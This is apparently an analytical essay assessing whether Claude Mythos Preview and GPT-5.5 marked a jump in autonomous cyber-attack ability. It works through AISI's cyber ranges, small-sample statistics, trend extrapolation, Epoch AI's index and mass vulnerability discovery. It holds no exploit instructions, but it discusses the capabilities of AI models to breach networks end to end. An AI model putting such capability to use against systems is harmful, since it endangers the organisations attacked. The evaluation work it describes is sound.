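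Anthropic published both the contracts and the scaffold for SCONE-bench, so other researchers can check its results and test models from other companies. But later models may train on the same 12 contracts, which would make their high scores harder to interpret. Testers could avoid this by keeping new tasks private until they have tested the current models, then publishing those tasks and building new ones from more recent flaws.

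## Does completing a whole simulated attack for the first time show a jump?

In April 2026, AISI reported that the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, one of AISI's private cyber ranges. This is good evidence of a new ability if earlier models were far from finishing, but much weaker evidence if they were already close.

The range's undefended company network has about 20 machines in four sections. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the model starts without any login details. It has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps, while Anthropic's system card gives a figure of "over 10 hours".

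In runs of up to 100 million tokens, the early Mythos Preview completed the attack 3 times out of 10 and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next-best model, never completed it and averaged 16 steps. The score therefore rose from 0% to 30% if we count completed attacks, and from 50% to 69% if we count steps. *How good is Mythos?* argues that the first completion doesn't imply a large jump, because Opus 4.6 reached step 28 in its best run.

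### How small gains add up over 32 steps

As with the stages of an exploit, steady gains at each step can look like a new skill if we count only complete attacks, and the effect is stronger over 32 steps. Suppose a model has the same chance of passing every step, whatever happened earlier, and a run ends at the first step it fails. If that chance is 90%, its chance of finishing the attack is 0.9³², or about 3%.

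| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Runs that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 38% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 97% makes the average run a bit more than twice as long, but it makes a completed attack 11 times as likely. In ten runs, the 90% model has about a 70% chance of never finishing, while the 97% model would finish about four times on average.

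Counting only completed attacks also hides partial progress. *How good is Mythos?* couldn't fit a trend line to the number of completed attacks because every older model had completed none.

### Some steps are much harder than others

The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard and independent, which we can check against the real results. An average of 16 steps, like that of Opus 4.6, corresponds to a chance of about 95.3% per step. At that rate, the model should finish 22% of its runs and would have only a 9% chance of finishing none out of ten. The early Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps corresponds to 97.6% per step, so it should finish 46% of its runs, but it finished 30%. Both models did worse than the calculation predicts. Bad luck could explain this, but so could a few steps being much harder than the rest.

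Another model's results support the same conclusion. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI cautions that the step counts don't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for that step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

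A step on one range can be much harder than a step on another. AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has only seven steps. A model with a 95% chance of passing each one would finish about 70% of the time, yet neither Opus 4.6 nor the early Mythos Preview ever finished it. The early Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both got stuck on ordinary IT systems before reaching the industrial equipment.

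Steps also affect each other. A password stolen early in an attack may open several machines later, and tokens spent on one obstacle are no longer available for the next. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a test of whole attack scenarios, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they must put them in sequence or fix their own errors.

A single hard step can make the argument about gradual progress misleading. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of passing each of the 32 steps except one, where its chance is only 5%. It finishes about 4% of its runs. If its successor passes the hard step 40% of the time and is no better at the others, it finishes about 29%. The average chance per step rises only from 96% to 97%, which looks like slow, steady progress even though the successor can do something its predecessor almost never could.

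Opus 4.6's best run shows that none of the first 28 steps was completely beyond the model, but it leaves open whether the model could have completed the last four. The run was unusual, since the model's other nine runs must have averaged fewer than 15 steps.

### The wider debate about sudden abilities

The argument that a scoring rule can create an apparent leap comes from *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). That paper responded to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which described abilities that are near chance level in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones.

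Schaeffer and colleagues used the same kind of formula as the one above. If a model has a probability p of getting each part of an answer right, its chance of getting all L parts right is roughly pᴸ. They acknowledged that the parts aren't independent, but the formula matched the shape of the published results. They tested it on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. The ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly when only a completely correct answer counted, but the models improved steadily with size when the researchers measured how far the same answers were from the correct ones.

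They also found that some models appeared to score zero only because the test had too few questions. With more questions, even the small models did better than chance. Ten runs of a cyber range are also too few to reliably distinguish a model that never finishes from one that finishes 3% of the time.

Later research has disputed how much this explains. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different stages of training on two multiple-choice exams. Performance improved only after a model's general error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the researchers measured performance by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures.

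The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises how Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) looked for jumps across a large collection of tests. In its example, four models, from smallest to largest, score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call the last rise a jump, but it would fall below their threshold.

These studies show that a finer score won't always turn a jump into a smooth curve, so we have to look at both scores. They don't establish which explanation is right for Mythos Preview, because they follow models as they grow or as training continues, while The Last Ones compares finished products that companies trained in different ways.

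### What a completed attack means for an attacker

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is partly about what a score indicates about mastery of the task. An attacker who wants to take over a network without expert help needs a completed attack, so a gradual gain in reliability can produce an abrupt practical change.

According to AISI, a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. At that price, a model that passes each step 90% of the time would need an average of about 29 runs per completed attack, or roughly $2,500. A model that passes each step 97% of the time would need fewer than three, or about $225. The less reliable model's repeated failures may also alert the victim.

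Partial progress is useful to many attackers. A criminal who controls half of a company's machines may already have data to sell. A skilled attacker could also take over when the model gets stuck, then let it continue. A rise from 16 to 22 steps matters to them even if the model never finishes alone. The first complete attack matters mostly to people who couldn't have done the remaining steps themselves.

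AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once given network access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, a question it later examined with harder ranges such as Zero Energy.

### How much can ten runs show?

Mythos Preview's three completions against none for Opus 4.6 are not decisive, because each model had only 10 runs. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two success rates with few observations, gives the probability that luck alone would produce a difference at least this large. If both models were equally likely to finish, any three of the 20 runs could have been the successful ones, which gives 1,140 possible combinations. All three belong to Mythos Preview in 120 of these and to Opus 4.6 in another 120. The probability of such a one-sided result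 is therefore 240 out of 1,140, or about 21%.

The 21% probability means that the completions alone are weak evidence of a difference, not that there is a 21% chance the models are equal. A model that finishes a quarter of its runs would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the early Mythos Preview's finishing rate runs from about 7% to 65%. With ten runs each and no completions by the old model, the new one would have to finish at least five times to bring that probability below the usual 5% threshold.

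Counting completed steps gives more information than counting completed attacks, because it distinguishes a run that stalled at step 5 from one that stalled at step 28. But one obstacle can end a whole run, so ten runs of 32 steps aren't 320 independent observations.

We can roughly estimate the uncertainty from the published figures. The early Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps in total. Its three full runs account for 96 of them, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average across all its runs. With this much variation between runs, the standard error of the six-step gap is at least 2.6 steps, so the gap is at most about 2.3 times its standard error. That is better evidence of an improvement than the completions provide, but the size of the improvement remains very uncertain.

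### The later checkpoint and GPT-5.5

In May, AISI published results for the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, the first model to complete Cooling Tower. The table shows the number of completed attacks in ten runs.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 (first reported as 2) | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 | 3 |

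The later checkpoint's lead over Opus 4.6 is much harder to attribute to luck. It completed The Last Ones 6 times and Opus 4.6 never did. By Fisher's test, a difference that large would occur about 1% of the time if the two models were equally reliable. The evidence that it was better than the early checkpoint is weaker, because a difference as large as 6 against 3 would occur about 37% of the time if the two checkpoints were equally reliable. Cooling Tower adds some evidence, but the result of 3 against 0 there is no more convincing than the same result on The Last Ones.

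Reports of GPT-5.5's result differ. The Decoder's first report, based on AISI's original evaluation, gave 2 completions in 10 attempts. AISI's May post gave 3 in 10 and didn't explain the change. The later figure may come from a different variant of the model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* refers to the model in AISI's May chart as GPT-5.5-Cyber, but AISI's own text calls it GPT-5.5.

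It is reasonable to use 3, AISI's more recent figure, and mention the earlier one, though the choice makes little difference to the comparison. Both figures are consistent with GPT-5.5 being as reliable as the early Mythos Preview, and neither proves that the later checkpoint was better on The Last Ones. If we use 3 and combine both ranges, the probability of a lead over GPT-5.5 as large as the later checkpoint's is about 7%. The same calculation gives about 0.1% for the later checkpoint's lead over Opus 4.6.

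More tokens probably wouldn't have made the later checkpoint finish every time. McFadyen and colleagues found that the checkpoint's average progress on The Last Ones levelled off below the maximum within the 100-million-token limit. The oldest model they tested on the range, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also levelled off, but probably because it reached the limit of its ability much earlier in the attack.

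### More runs and more ranges

More runs would help show whether a model that has never finished is incapable or just unreliable. If Opus 4.6 and the early Mythos Preview had each made 20 attempts at the same success rates, Mythos Preview would have finished 6 times and Opus 4.6 never, and the probability of such a difference by luck would have fallen from 21% to 2%. Ten more runs of Opus 4.6 would have cost about $850. Telling the two Mythos Preview checkpoints apart would take about 30 runs each, if their true success rates were 60% and 30%.

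Testers don't need the same number of runs for every model. AISI has released optstop, an open-source tool that continues a test while the results are uncertain and stops it once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

It also helps to require more than one success before crediting a model with an ability. For CTF tasks, McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as able to solve a task only if it succeeded in at least two of its five attempts. A model that finishes a range 3% of the time has about a 30% chance of finishing at least once in ten runs, but only a 4% chance of finishing twice. On The Last Ones, the early Mythos Preview would pass a two-success rule, and so would GPT-5.5 on either of its published figures. Kimi K3 would not, because it finished only once in ten attempts.

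Repeated attempts at The Last Ones all test a model on the same network. A model may do well because it happens to be good at the hardest step, or badly because of one obstacle that rarely occurs elsewhere. Testing on different ranges makes the result less likely to depend on such a step or obstacle, so the later checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is valuable, even though three completions are few. Testers also need to publish partial scores for each range. Epoch AI had to leave the Cooling Tower result out of its Cyber-ECI because AISI gave only the number of completions, while the index uses the average number of steps completed.

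CyScenarioBench, which counts only runs that complete the whole scenario, provides some evidence from outside AISI. Epoch AI lists a score of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, a later Anthropic model, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. Mythos Preview could therefore also finish attacks outside AISI's networks. The scores don't show whether Opus 4.6 could already do the same, because Epoch AI lists no result for it on this test.

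## Was the gain larger than the trend predicted?

A new model usually beats the one before it, so a gain over a predecessor is weak evidence that progress has sped up. Scores on AISI's CTF tasks were already rising quickly. Models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete any expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at that level, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

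That is an average rise of about six percentage points a month. Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview, so a gain of about 12 points would have been ordinary at that pace. This is only a rough guide, because the average includes Mythos Preview's own result. To claim a step change in the sense of a departure from trend, we need to estimate what a leading model released in April 2026 should have scored, without using the new model's score.

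### Turning a surplus into months

An analyst can make that estimate in four steps:

1. List the earlier models that had the best score when they came out, leaving out the new model.
2. Put their scores on a scale where past progress looks roughly like a straight line. For quantities that keep doubling, this is a logarithmic scale. For percentages, it is often the logarithm of the odds (the logit), because a straight line in percentage points would eventually pass 100%.
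3. Fit a line to those scores by release date, and read off the predicted score for the new model's date.
4. Divide the new model's surplus over the prediction by the amount the line rises each month.

The result is the number of months the new model is ahead of trend. Many analysts apply this method to time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate. For a horizon that doubles at regular intervals, the formula is:

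months ahead = doubling time × log₂(actual horizon ÷ predicted horizon)

Suppose a new model's horizon is four times what the trend predicted, which is two doublings. The model is 9.4 months ahead of the trend if horizons double every 4.7 months, and 16 months ahead if they double every 8 months.

Changing the doubling time also changes the prediction. Suppose the last leading model had a horizon of 15 minutes, and the new one arrives 4.7 months later with a horizon of two hours. The faster trend predicts 30 minutes, so the new model is again 9.4 months ahead. The slower trend predicts about 23 minutes, so the new model is about 19 months ahead.

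The same method works for percentages. If the odds of success have been doubling every three months and the last leader scored 60%, a model released three months later should score 75%. A score of 80% would put it about 1.2 months ahead of the trend.

Individual models also scatter around the trend line. If earlier leaders were typically two months ahead of or behind it, a model three months ahead would not be unusual. The shaded band on a trend chart may not show this scatter. The bands in *How good is Mythos?*, for example, cover uncertainty about where the line runs, but not every other source of error.

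### AISI's cyber time horizons

AISI estimates horizons from its narrow suite of CTF-style tasks. Human experts completed over a third of the tasks while timed, and AISI relies on experts' estimates of how long the others would take. It then uses each model's success rates across the suite to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

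In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months. To check whether any one model was responsible for the result, AISI left out each model in turn and refitted the trend. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above both trends, so they beat the trend whether we choose 8 months or 4.7. A later AISI post described their results as some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since AISI began testing.

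The size of the surplus is much harder to establish. To find where a model's success rate falls to 80%, the tester needs tasks long enough for the model to start failing. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the low token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt after AISI removed the cap. A model with a 20-hour horizon and one with a 200-hour horizon could both produce results like these, so the results don't put a useful upper limit on either model's horizon.

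The lower limit is also uncertain. A model that can solve 80% of tasks of that length has about a 26% chance of solving six chosen at random, so six successes don't prove that Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is as long as eight hours. AISI has few human timings for these six tasks, so their true lengths are uncertain.

A rough calculation shows how much Mythos Preview's lead over the trend depends on its true time horizon. Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. If that was exactly on trend, a doubling time of 4.7 months would predict a horizon of about 40 minutes for Mythos Preview. The model would then be about 7 months ahead of the trend if its true horizon were two hours, 17 months ahead if it were eight hours, and 26 months ahead if it were 32 hours.

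Raising the token cap would make the problem worse. AISI reports that without the cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate horizons. Only longer tasks would solve this.

AISI's expert CTF results support a more cautious view. *How good is Mythos?* treats GPT-5.5 as essentially tied with Mythos Preview on AISI's tests, including the CTFs. It places one or both models roughly two months ahead of the earlier trend on some of the CTF levels. But that trend is fitted to so few earlier scores that the models could also be on trend or several months ahead.

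### The choice of start date

A trend's slope depends on the start date chosen for measuring it. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's estimates of the doubling time, which are 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. A model with four times the predicted horizon would be almost 20 months ahead of the trend at the slower rate and about 11 months ahead at the faster one.

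The trend in Epoch AI's index of general ability has a similar break. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer. For models that don't reason this way, the rate is 6 points a year. A score 3.5 points above the predicted one equals three months of progress at the faster rate and seven months at the slower one.

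A later start date for the trend leaves fewer models to fit, but it gives a better estimate of the recent pace because it excludes a period of slower progress that would make almost any current model look exceptional. Starting when reasoning models appeared is defensible because there is a technical reason for the change in pace. An analyst who tries several dates and reports only the most striking result could find a jump in almost any data. It is better to choose the date before looking at the new model's score, and to show how the answer changes with other reasonable dates.

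Estimates from separate studies can't simply be joined to make a longer trend. In June 2025, Peters estimated from five benchmarks that the best models had a horizon of six minutes at a 50% success rate, and that the horizon was doubling about every five months (*Extending cyber task horizons*, 2025). Lyptus Research later put Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026, at roughly three hours at the same success rate. Going from six minutes to three hours in eight months would mean doubling every 1.6 months, about three times as fast as either study found within its own data. Much of the apparent rise must come from differences in method. For instance, Peters gave models one attempt at each task, while Lyptus Research allowed two million tokens.

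Even a new version of the same test can distort a trend. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven models that the research non-profit METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its time-horizon test for software tasks. A doubling on the old version corresponded to a rise of about 2.3 times on the new one. Plotting early models on the old version and recent models on the new one would therefore make progress appear to speed up even if it hadn't. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch between the two versions would take about 31 models measured on both.

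Several estimates agree on a doubling time of around five months, which is still reassuring even though Lyptus Research and Peters both borrowed METR's method and AISI used a similar one. METR's data on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, according to AISI, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. One new model has little effect on a slope fitted to many, so that small change isn't evidence against a jump.

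### Is Mythos Preview one month ahead or seven?

Two analyses of Mythos Preview's cyber scores reached very different answers within about a month of each other.

| | *How good is Mythos?* | Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2026 | June 2026 |
| Mythos Preview | 0.75 months ahead | 7 months ahead |
| Uncertainty | 90th percentile: 2.6 months | 90% interval: 3 to 13 months |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.36 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
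| Uncertainty | 90th percentile: 4.8 months | 90% interval: 1 to 5 months |
| Tests | A handful, including CyberGym | About fifteen, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym |
| Method | Median of the separate results | One ability score per model |

*How good is Mythos?* fits a separate logit trend to each test with enough earlier scores. It then resamples the data many times, each time calculating how far ahead the model is on every test and taking the median. The post describes the result as a sanity check and warns that the estimates depend on statistical assumptions that may not hold.

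Epoch AI adapted the Cyber-ECI from its index of general ability. That kind of index gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, then chooses the values that best fit all the published scores. In simplified form, the expected score is:

score = maximum × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(ability − difficulty)))

Here, the maximum is the highest attainable score, and s describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose two tests both have an s of 1, but one has a difficulty of 0 and the other has a difficulty of 3. A model with an ability of 3 would score 95% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. A successor with an ability of 5 would score 99% and 88%, a gain of 4 points on the easy test and 38 on the hard one.

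This method can also compare models that took different tests, if enough other models took overlapping sets of tests. So Epoch AI could use ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which were too new to have trends of their own. It fitted a straight line to the leading models' index values since early 2025 and measured how far Mythos Preview's value was above the line.

### Where the six-month difference comes from

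The two analyses estimate that GPT-5.5 was 1.36 and 3 months ahead of the trend, and their ranges overlap substantially. For Mythos Preview, the 90th percentile of the first estimate is below the bottom of the second estimate's interval. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from something that affected Mythos Preview more than GPT-5.5.

The checkpoint is one such factor, because *How good is Mythos?* relied on AISI's and Microsoft's results for the early version of Mythos Preview, while Epoch AI's seven-month estimate is for the stronger April version.

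Saturation is another problem, because a score near the top of a test is hard to convert into months of progress. *How good is Mythos?* finds Mythos Preview almost exactly on trend on CyberGym. The rise from 66.6% to 83.1% multiplies the odds of success by 2.5 if the highest achievable score is 100%, by 3 with Epoch AI's maximum of 95%, and by 12 if the true maximum is 85%. A lower maximum would also steepen the trend through the earlier scores, but by less, because those scores were further from the top. Mythos Preview could therefore be on trend or well ahead of it, depending on how many of the tasks are faulty.

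The new tests had a large effect too. Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos Preview's lead to ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-bench, the smart-contract test. Mythos Preview did particularly well on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which came out too late to be included in *How good is Mythos?*.

The estimated gain also depends on how the analyst combines the tests. Suppose a model is 0, 0.5, 1, 7 and 9 months ahead of the trend on five tests. The median is 1 month and the average is 3.5. If the two lowest results come from saturated tests and the analyst drops them, the median rises to 7. The median protects the estimate from one contaminated or badly scored test, but it can hide a gain that shows up only on the harder tests if most of the tests are too easy. An index gives less weight to a test on which every strong model scores about the same, as long as the analyst has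 set the right maximum score.

On balance, Epoch AI's estimate is the better guide to the model that Anthropic gave its partners, because it is based on that checkpoint and on harder tests. Even the bottom of its interval is three months ahead of trend. However, most of the tests in the index measure exploit development and only CTI-REALM focuses on defence, so the seven months mainly measure progress in exploit development.

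The links between the old and new tests are also weak, because only a few models had taken both ExploitGym and the older tests by June. A small error in matching the tests' scales could therefore change the surplus. If the new tests stretched differences by the same factor Costa found between METR's two versions, seven months would shrink to about six.

### A perfect score that may come from another test

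One of Epoch AI's inputs appears to be wrong. In its catalogue of tests, Epoch AI describes SCONE-bench as a set of 405 smart contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. It gives Mythos Preview a score of 100%, citing a statement by Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic that the model exploited "every vulnerability tested". But that statement was about the updated version of the test, which has 12 contracts from 2026.

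If so, the 100% means 12 out of 12, and Epoch AI has compared it with other models' scores on a different set of 405 contracts. Even if the 12 were a random sample of those 405, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would extend down to about 74%. They aren't a random sample, since they all come from later thefts, and they may be easier or harder than the older contracts.

Wrongly entering a perfect score distorts this kind of index especially strongly. Under the formula above, no finite ability gives an expected score of exactly 100%, so the entry pulls the model's estimated ability upwards, limited only by its results on other tests. This probably makes Mythos Preview's surplus too large.

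The size of the error depends on how much weight SCONE-bench carries in the index. Epoch AI could check this by refitting the index without the SCONE-bench score, or by entering the 12-contract version as a separate test. Mythos Preview would probably still be ahead of trend, because ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the cyber ranges also show large gains. Until someone reruns the index, it is safer to treat the seven-month figure as provisional and possibly somewhat high.

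### Release dates and single-developer trends

How many months ahead a model appears also depends on the date assigned to each model. *How good is Mythos?* dates most models from when they became generally available. Mythos Preview was not generally available, so the post uses the day Anthropic published its system card. This favours Mythos Preview, because other developers often finish a model, or share it with selected customers, weeks before its public release.

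A delay that is the same for every model doesn't affect the surplus, because it shifts the new model and the trend line equally. Dating one model by a different event from the others distorts the surplus. If Anthropic had opened Mythos Preview to the public three months after announcing it, using the later date would have cut Epoch AI's estimate from seven months to four. The date of first outside access is better for measuring technical progress, if testers can find it for every model. Someone planning defences against ordinary criminals may care more about general availability.

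A trend based on only one developer's models can make a gain look larger than it would against all developers' models. To show that Mythos Preview was a break in general ability, Anthropic plotted only its own models on its own version of Epoch AI's general index, which put Mythos Preview 5 to 7 months ahead of trend. When *How good is Mythos?* compared it with leading models from all developers, the estimates fell to between 1 and 2 months, and some of the ranges included zero.

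A company that has fallen behind can make a large gain just by catching up with its competitors. Its own trend will then show a jump, even though the field as a whole has moved no faster than before. That trend measures only the company's progress, so the baseline for a claim about what AI can do should be the best model from any developer. On ExploitGym, for example, the baseline would be GPT-5.4, which was well ahead of Opus 4.6.

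A gain can also look less impressive when compared with the company's own trend. On the 12 smart contracts, Mythos Preview took 75% more money than the next-best model. But Cheng and colleagues report that the amount taken by successive Anthropic models had been doubling every 1.1 months before Opus 4.5, and every 0.7 months since. A 75% lead is about 0.8 of a doubling, or less than a month of progress at either rate. The faster rate is a poor baseline for Mythos Preview because the company included that model when calculating it.

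### What happened to the trend after April

In May, AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Later models can help settle this. Suppose a model in April is 9.4 months ahead of a trend in which time horizons double every 4.7 months. If the jump was isolated and progress returned to its old pace, the leading model in September should still be about 9.4 months ahead of the old trend. If time horizons began doubling every three months instead, the lead would grow to about 12 months.

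AISI's published horizons and Epoch AI's June index can't show whether GPT-6 Astra beat the trend, because both predate its release in September. Irregular, which runs the FrontierCyber test, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two results aren't enough to show whether a gain of that size was unusual.

A forecast made before the test can serve as a baseline when there is no trend to fit. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed. The model came out on 3 September, so AISI's forecast was wrong by at least four months.

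The Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI kept revising its forecasts upwards during 2026, and that progress still exceeded them. The forecasts therefore weren't based only on the slow progress of earlier years, and their failure is evidence that the gain was larger than well-informed observers expected. But Help Net Security notes that a mistake in the range's router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines, so some of AISI's surprise may reflect a test that was easier than its designers intended, rather than the models' capabilities.

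The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing no evidence that "this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". The missed forecast suggests that progress was faster than expected, but it isn't enough to estimate a new doubling time. To do that, testers would need to run Astra, Mythos Preview and several earlier leading models under the same conditions, on a set of tasks that are long enough for every model to fail some.

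## Could older models, existing tools or more money have found the same flaws?

Scores and trends compare a new model with earlier ones, but reports of the flaws it found in real software often include no comparison. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that earlier searches had missed, but this doesn't show that Opus 4.6 would have missed it, because perhaps nobody had asked Opus 4.6 to read that code.

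To learn what the new model adds, evaluators have to repeat the search with an older model, a conventional tool or a human expert in its place. They must give the replacement the same code, budget and amount of human help, and check its reports just as strictly.

Suppose a company searches a program with two models and spends $50,000 on each. The new model finds 60 real flaws and the old one finds 45, with 40 in common. The new model therefore finds 20 flaws that the old one misses, and misses five that the old one finds. If the old model finds 55 when the company doubles its budget, more spending can close much of the gap. Readers couldn't learn any of this from an announcement that the new model found 60 flaws.

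False alarms matter because engineers have limited time to check reports. If they can check 100 reports, they will confirm 90 flaws when nine in ten reports are real, but only 50 when half are. A model that raises fewer false alarms can therefore help a team repair more flaws even if it doesn't find more.

### Ten thousand flaws and $100 million

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first update on Project Glasswing. Several partners told the company that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The update doesn't compare the effort they put in before and after they started using the model.

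Epoch AI looked for the effect in public records of software flaws, known as CVEs. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of high- and critical-severity flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. These records lag behind discovery, so they probably miss many of the flaws found in those months and include some found earlier.

The rise coincides with both the release of Mythos Preview and a surge in spending. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million for each of 50 partners if they used it all. Nobody knows how many flaws the partners would have found with $2 million of Opus 4.6 each. Comparing them with similar companies outside the project wouldn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the money, because the partners received both together. Some partners also used other models. Palo Alto Networks claimed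 to have done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, and it credited several models, including OpenAI's.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* puts the cost of finding a flaw worth acting on at a few thousand dollars. At that price, a budget of tens of millions of dollars would be enough to find 10,000 flaws, which is roughly the partners' total.

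Anthropic itself also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By late May, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be of high or critical severity. Anthropic used the 62.4% rate to project nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws in total. That projection assumes the reviewed flaws were typical, but Echo, a software supply-chain company, thinks Anthropic probably didn't choose them at random.

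Mythos Preview's severity ratings also need checking. Of the 88 flaws with published security advisories, 27 had received CVE numbers. Help Net Security uses figures that Echo compiled to compare the model's ratings of those 27 with ratings from independent scoring and the software's maintainers. The model overstated the severity of 13 of them. It rated eight as critical, and only one kept that rating after review. Epoch AI nevertheless concludes that Mythos Preview judges severity better than earlier models did. Both findings could be true, because an older model might have done worse on the same 27 flaws, but the comparison didn't include one.

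Anthropic acknowledges that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws. Within three weeks of launching a security product based on Opus 4.7, it reported that customers had used the model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. About a month before the April announcement, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Because Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws but weak at developing exploits, a newer model had less room for a leap in discovery than in exploit development.

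### What AISLE showed the small models

The strongest claim that older or cheaper models could have done the same work came from AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Fort, reports that small open models recovered much of the analysis behind the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

One of these was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. AISLE extracted the faulty function, explained what the function did and which value came from the network, and asked eight models to assess it for security flaws in a single request, without tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was harder. One model explained the whole problem and another explained much of it, but a third called the code robust. Fort acknowledges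 that the prompts often contained hints, such as what kind of behaviour to consider.

AISLE did measure false alarms on safe code, though at first only with a short practice program that looks vulnerable but isn't. Several small models judged the program correctly, while many larger ones didn't. Fort first ran this test in May 2025, and Opus 4.6 now passes it. The exercise is very well known, so models may have seen it in training.

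AISLE tested the repaired FreeBSD function only after a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that one of the small models still called it vulnerable. On 9 April, the company published results for six models, each run three times on the faulty code and three times on the repaired code. The models called the faulty code vulnerable in all 18 runs and the repaired code vulnerable in 12 of 18.

Those rates would make a search of a whole program almost useless without further checks. Suppose ten of a program's 10,000 functions are faulty. A model with those rates would flag all ten, along with about 6,660 sound functions, so only one alarm in 667 would be real. Ordinary code may cause fewer false alarms than a repaired function that closely resembles the faulty one. But even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the model would wrongly flag about 500 functions while finding the ten flaws.

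One small model, GPT-OSS-120b, did much better. It was right about the repaired function all three times, and it was also the model that fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. But three correct answers are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 63%, and it wrongly called the practice program vulnerable.

Whoever selects the passage of code has already done much of the searching. One commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared AISLE's test to telling a needle from a single straw. To find a flaw in a whole codebase, a model must also decide where to look, follow data from one file to another and abandon false leads.

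Fort agrees that his tests were not searches of whole codebases, and treats the results as an upper limit on what the small models would achieve in such a search. He argues that a good scaffold can divide the program into suitable passages, supply the context and filter out false alarms, so that cheap models can examine all of it.

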